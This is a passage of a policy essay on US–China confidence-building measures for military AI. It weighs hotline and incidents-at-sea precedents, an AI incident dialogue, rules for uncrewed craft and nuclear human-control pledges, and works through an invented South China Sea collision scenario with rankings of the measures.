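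The scheme uses ordinary technology, and Altmann says armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But it would show only that an officer gave a command, so an officer who approved a target after two seconds would pass the check. A country could also leave some weapons out of the scheme. To deter that, Gubrud and Altmann propose in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and each country's own intelligence be used as well. The United States and China are unlikely to accept all these measures soon, though Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the codes without a treaty.

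### The Cold War precedents

Most proposals borrow from two American–Soviet agreements. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, connected by cable with a radio circuit as backup, and each government had to ensure that messages reached its leader promptly. Kennedy (1963) said it would help to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

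The link proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. An AI incident line should serve a similar purpose, allowing one side to explain an alarming movement before the other has to guess what it means.

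But Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiating during a crisis. They also argue that it becomes less effective if ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. For example, a message about a stray drone might reach Beijing within minutes, but answers to Beijing's questions might take a day.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their ships had been bumping each other and aircraft had practised attacks on the other side's ships. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required aircraft to approach with caution, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each country also had to give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, report incidents through its naval attachés and attend a yearly review. A protocol in 1973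 extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

Incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from about 100 a year to about 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo (2012) writes that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour over the next forty years. This somewhat overstates its effect, since Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in 1988. Relations were also improving when the two countries signed the agreement, so it may not account for all of the early fall.

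Better evidence comes from September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese recovery effort. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American fleet commander, Sylvester Foley, as saying that he told the Soviets to "cut it out," and they did. The yearly reviews also lasted. According to the US Navy, one took place in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea.

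An agreement like the 1972 US-Soviet one on incidents at sea would be harder to reach with China. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that the US-Soviet agreements came during a thaw, when the two sides were roughly equal in strength and wanted to spend less on arms. American and Soviet forces also met all over the world, while most worrying encounters with China take place near its coast. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* uses this contrast to argue against copying the 1972 text, and adds that international rules already cover collisions.

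Doshi (2020), who later worked on China policy in Biden's White House, finds the American–Chinese versions, the MMCA and the encounter memorandums, less binding, detailed and effective than the 1972 agreement. Negotiators in 1972 also did not have to plan for uncrewed ships.

### A standing incident dialogue

Godek and Elmgren's proposal, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, would give the agreed incident channel the rules it lacks. Officials would define risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, which would cover both military and civilian matters.

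The military subgroup might agree, for example, that each side must report any of its armed drone boats that has been out of contact for 30 minutes within 50 miles of the other side's ships. A duty officer could follow that rule without first deciding what "serious" means.

Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would have civilian agencies run the notification channel itself. One option is for the State Department to run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models, and for China's foreign ministry to run the Chinese end with the internet regulator. They point out that China did not answer hotline calls after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999, and that a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours to arrange. But Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*,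 says that American officials reportedly used the link to reassure China in 2020.

A civilian channel might be more likely to survive a dispute over Taiwan, but it would be poorly suited to military accidents. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that needs an urgent, large-scale response, and they would have clearly hostile acts by a state handled elsewhere. A drone accident that killed two sailors might be too small to meet this definition, and the sailors' government might not yet know whether the act was hostile. Godek and Elmgren's military subgroup would therefore need its own duty officers.

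The dialogue would take officials' time and cause some embarrassment. The United States might also have to make concessions on other subjects to get China to attend. China would be helping to make American patrols safer, which is one reason it has left hotlines unanswered. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines this habit.

Each side would know at once if the other missed a meeting or didn't answer a call, but an unreported accident would be harder to notice, particularly in the other side's waters. Regular use would at least show whether the line works, as on the link between Washington and Moscow, where operators exchange test messages every hour.

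### Rules for uncrewed craft

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) has the most detailed plan for encounters at sea and in the air. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the longer CNAS report, finds that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum on encounters appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum tells commanders not to point lasers at people on the other side but gives no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

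He suggests that the United States first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. The two countries could then make small amendments through the MMCA. A fuller agreement could provide shared radio frequencies and a signal for a craft that has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. Either side could also announce areas where its uncrewed craft would operate unarmed during a tense period. Kahl's response to Sisson adds a pledge that a person must approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters.

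These rules would limit how the United States could use armed drones near China, and a loss-of-control signal would alert the PLA to a craft it might want to seize. China would give up a low-risk way to harass patrols, since damaging a drone kills nobody. China might also seem to accept that the patrols are legitimate.

A warship's crew could film most breaches, such as a drone that comes too close, but could not see whether a person had approved a shot. Outsiders also could not readily check Shugart's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, as his CNAS table of observable features shows.

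Rules also do little to prevent deliberate acts. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart says this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft, but CNAS doubts that better rules would have prevented it. The CNAS plan would also let either country suspend nearly all the new rules at any time. That makes the rules easier to accept but less likely to last through a crisis. However, announcing a suspension would be a useful warning.

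### Two nuclear pledges

The Lima statement covers human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A wider pledge would also cover human control over the warning that comes before that decision and the steps that carry it out. The working-level talks that CNAS recommends could start from the wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022.

Those talks would have to cover what people check as well as whether a person is present, because a duty officer who sees only the words "attack detected" adds almost nothing to the machine's output. The earlier false-alarm example suggests a better rule, which is that people must check the alarm against data from a separate kind of sensor before it reaches a leader as a confirmed attack. Each side could describe its sequence of checks without revealing where its radars are or how quickly it could launch.

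Such a pledge would change little for the United States, though Trump's officials would have to publicly restore a rule they cancelled along with Biden's memorandum. China might find it harder to accept, because it has more reason to fear delay and would have to discuss a warning system that it keeps largely secret. Outsiders probably couldn't detect a breach, and might learn of one only after a leader had acted on a false alarm.

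Kahl also proposes that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would reduce the fear that an intruder is about to cut leaders off from their missiles. A ban on all cyber interference would be clearer than one limited to AI, because the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to tell whether the intruder used AI.

A promise not to interfere with networks that the other side's nuclear forces use would also be much harder to accept. In a war over Taiwan, each military might want to attack networks that the other's nuclear and conventional forces share. Officials would also have to decide whether spying counts as interference. A victim might keep quiet about a breach to avoid revealing how it detected the intruder. A state could therefore break the promise for years, and the other side would probably find out during a crisis.

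### Sharing test methods and rehearsing crises

Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI, along with documents that describe the process but contain no code. They could explain, for instance, how they test a ship-recognition system in fog without saying how well it scored. MacCarthy and Schonander want a civilian exchange about dangerous models and unreliable software. This exchange involves no bargain, so neither government would have to check on the other.

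*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that countries disclose known faults in their military AI systems. If a disclosed fault later caused an accident, other countries would find the owner's explanation easier to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that a collision was an accident. Owners claim a malfunction after 95% of accidents, but also after 80% of deliberate attacks. The claim alone raises the chance of an accident only to 64%. Now suppose that the collision matches a fault on a list the owner shared earlier, which happens in 50% of accidents and 10% of attacks:

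P(accident given match) = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

The chance rises to 88%, but only if the fault is hard to stage. If 40% of attacks also matched the list, perhaps because attackers copied it, the chance would be only 65%.

The militaries would probably share only faults that they had already fixed or that an enemy could not easily exploit. Shoker and colleagues also warn that tests reveal only part of what a large model can do. A country could hand over excellent documents and then ignore them, and outsiders would probably not know until something went wrong.

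Joint crisis exercises would prepare the people who have to interpret such explanations. In his response to Sisson, Sun proposes joint simulations, advance notice of new deployments and reports after operations. Kahl proposes giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and exchanging safety lessons afterwards.

The Brookings–Tsinghua games show that Americans and Chinese can play through a crisis together using fictional countries. An official version should include the duty officers who would answer a real call. Each side would learn something about how the other reacts under pressure, which would worry intelligence officers in both countries. A government could also send junior staff with a script, but the other side would soon notice. Notices of large exercises are easier to check, because satellites could often spot an unannounced exercise. Such notices can also continue during a war.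 Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information on missile launches with the United States after it invaded Ukraine.

### A collision, hour by hour

Ruhl argued for an AI hotline by describing a scenario in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea. The following invented case is also set there, in January 2027. An uncrewed, unarmed 40-metre American vessel is sailing at night. After a software update, it mistakes the lights at either end of a Chinese patrol ship for two small boats and steers between them. The collision kills two Chinese sailors. A second American vessel with the same software is 12 miles away.

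| Time after the collision | Without new measures | What a measure would change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (2 a.m. in Beijing, 1 p.m. in Washington) | The Chinese captain radios the vessel and nobody answers. Its operators in California lose the picture and suspect jamming. | **Encounter rules:** The vessel signals that it is out of control, and an operator answers on a shared frequency. |
| 1 hour | The captain reports an attack. A US destroyer heads for the damaged vessel, which the Chinese are starting to tow away. | **Encounter rules:** The destroyer keeps its distance, and the Chinese leave the vessel alone while the two sides talk. |
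| 2 hours | American officials look for someone in Beijing who will take a call at 4 a.m. | **Standing dialogue:** A duty officer receives a message in an agreed format and knows whom to wake. |
| 4 hours | A fake video shows an American admiral boasting of the attack. Chinese decision-support software raises its estimate of American hostility. | **Joint exercises:** Officers have practised checking a message before they act on it. |
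| 8 hours | China moves missile launchers out of their bases. An American cyber team enters a military network to find out why. | **Cyber pledge:** The team stays out of networks that serve nuclear forces. |
| 10 hours | A Chinese satellite wrongly reports a missile launch. | **Wider nuclear pledge:** Officers check a separate sensor before the alarm reaches Xi as a confirmed attack. |
| 24 hours | American engineers find the fault, but Beijing does not believe them. | **Exchange of testing practice:** The fault resembles one that the Americans had described months before. |

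The first two hours matter most, because a convincing explanation then could prevent much of what follows. Only the encounter rules and the standing dialogue would help that early. The nuclear pledges would matter only if the crisis had already become very dangerous, but a mistake at that point could kill millions of people.

An early report could also do harm, even if the sender was honest. The operators in California suspect jamming, so their first message might accuse China of causing the accident. The agreed format should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects. If the United States also said the fault affected only one vessel, and the second one hit another Chinese ship an hour later, Chinese officers would have good reason to think the first message was a trick. The Americans should stop every vessel with the same software before offering any reassurance.

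A government that had ordered the collision could falsely report an accident to gain time to move its forces. The receiver should therefore look for visible actions that would hinder an attack. The claim of an accident is more believable if the second vessel stops and the destroyer stays away, and less believable if American bombers take off while the message is arriving.

A drone's owner could switch on the loss-of-control signal to excuse harassment, and the other side could imitate it to justify seizing a working drone. Someone else could forge an entire message, which is why Kahl wants agreed ways to verify the text and voice of official communications. In this case, within the first hour, the United States could also give a trusted intermediary a code computed from the operator's recordings, as Altmann suggests for attacks. This would show that nobody had edited the recordings later,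 but it could not prove that the software fault was real.

### Which measures to try first

The rankings below, with 1 as the best, are a judgement based on the costs and the collision case. "Risk removed" assumes that both countries keep the agreement.

| Measure | Feasibility | Risk removed | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing practice | 1 | 6 | Rarely |
| Standing incident dialogue | 2 | 4 | Often |
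| Rules for uncrewed craft | 3 | 2 | Usually |
| Joint crisis exercises | 4 | 5 | Usually |
| Wider nuclear pledge | 5 | 3 | Almost never |
| No cyberattacks on nuclear command | 6 | 1 | Sometimes, perhaps too late |

Exchanging testing practices is the most feasible measure because it can begin with civilian AI and each side decides how much to share. It also reduces risk the least, since it would not prevent a collision and would help only a little after one. A standing dialogue could be part of talks the governments have already agreed to hold, but it needs military officers, and neither side is publicly known to have included any.

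The cyber pledge ranks first for reducing risk because an intrusion could make leaders fear losing their nuclear forces, and that fear alone might lead them to act. The wider nuclear pledge ranks lower because people who check an alarm can still misjudge it. Both pledges address unlikely events with enormous consequences. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the next accident would rank the encounter rules above both.

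The rankings conflict most over the cyber pledge, which would remove the most risk but is the hardest to agree on. They conflict less once they account for cheating. A pledge that would halve a danger is worth little if each side thinks the other has only a one in ten chance of keeping it. The encounter rules then seem the best option, because breaches are visible and the two navies already meet to discuss similar ones.

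The United States could also announce, without waiting for a treaty or a summit, that its uncrewed vessels will follow the 2014 rules, answer radio calls and signal when they are out of control. Shugart accepts that an American first move could make China suspect a trap. But Chinese captains could check the promise the next time they met one of these vessels.
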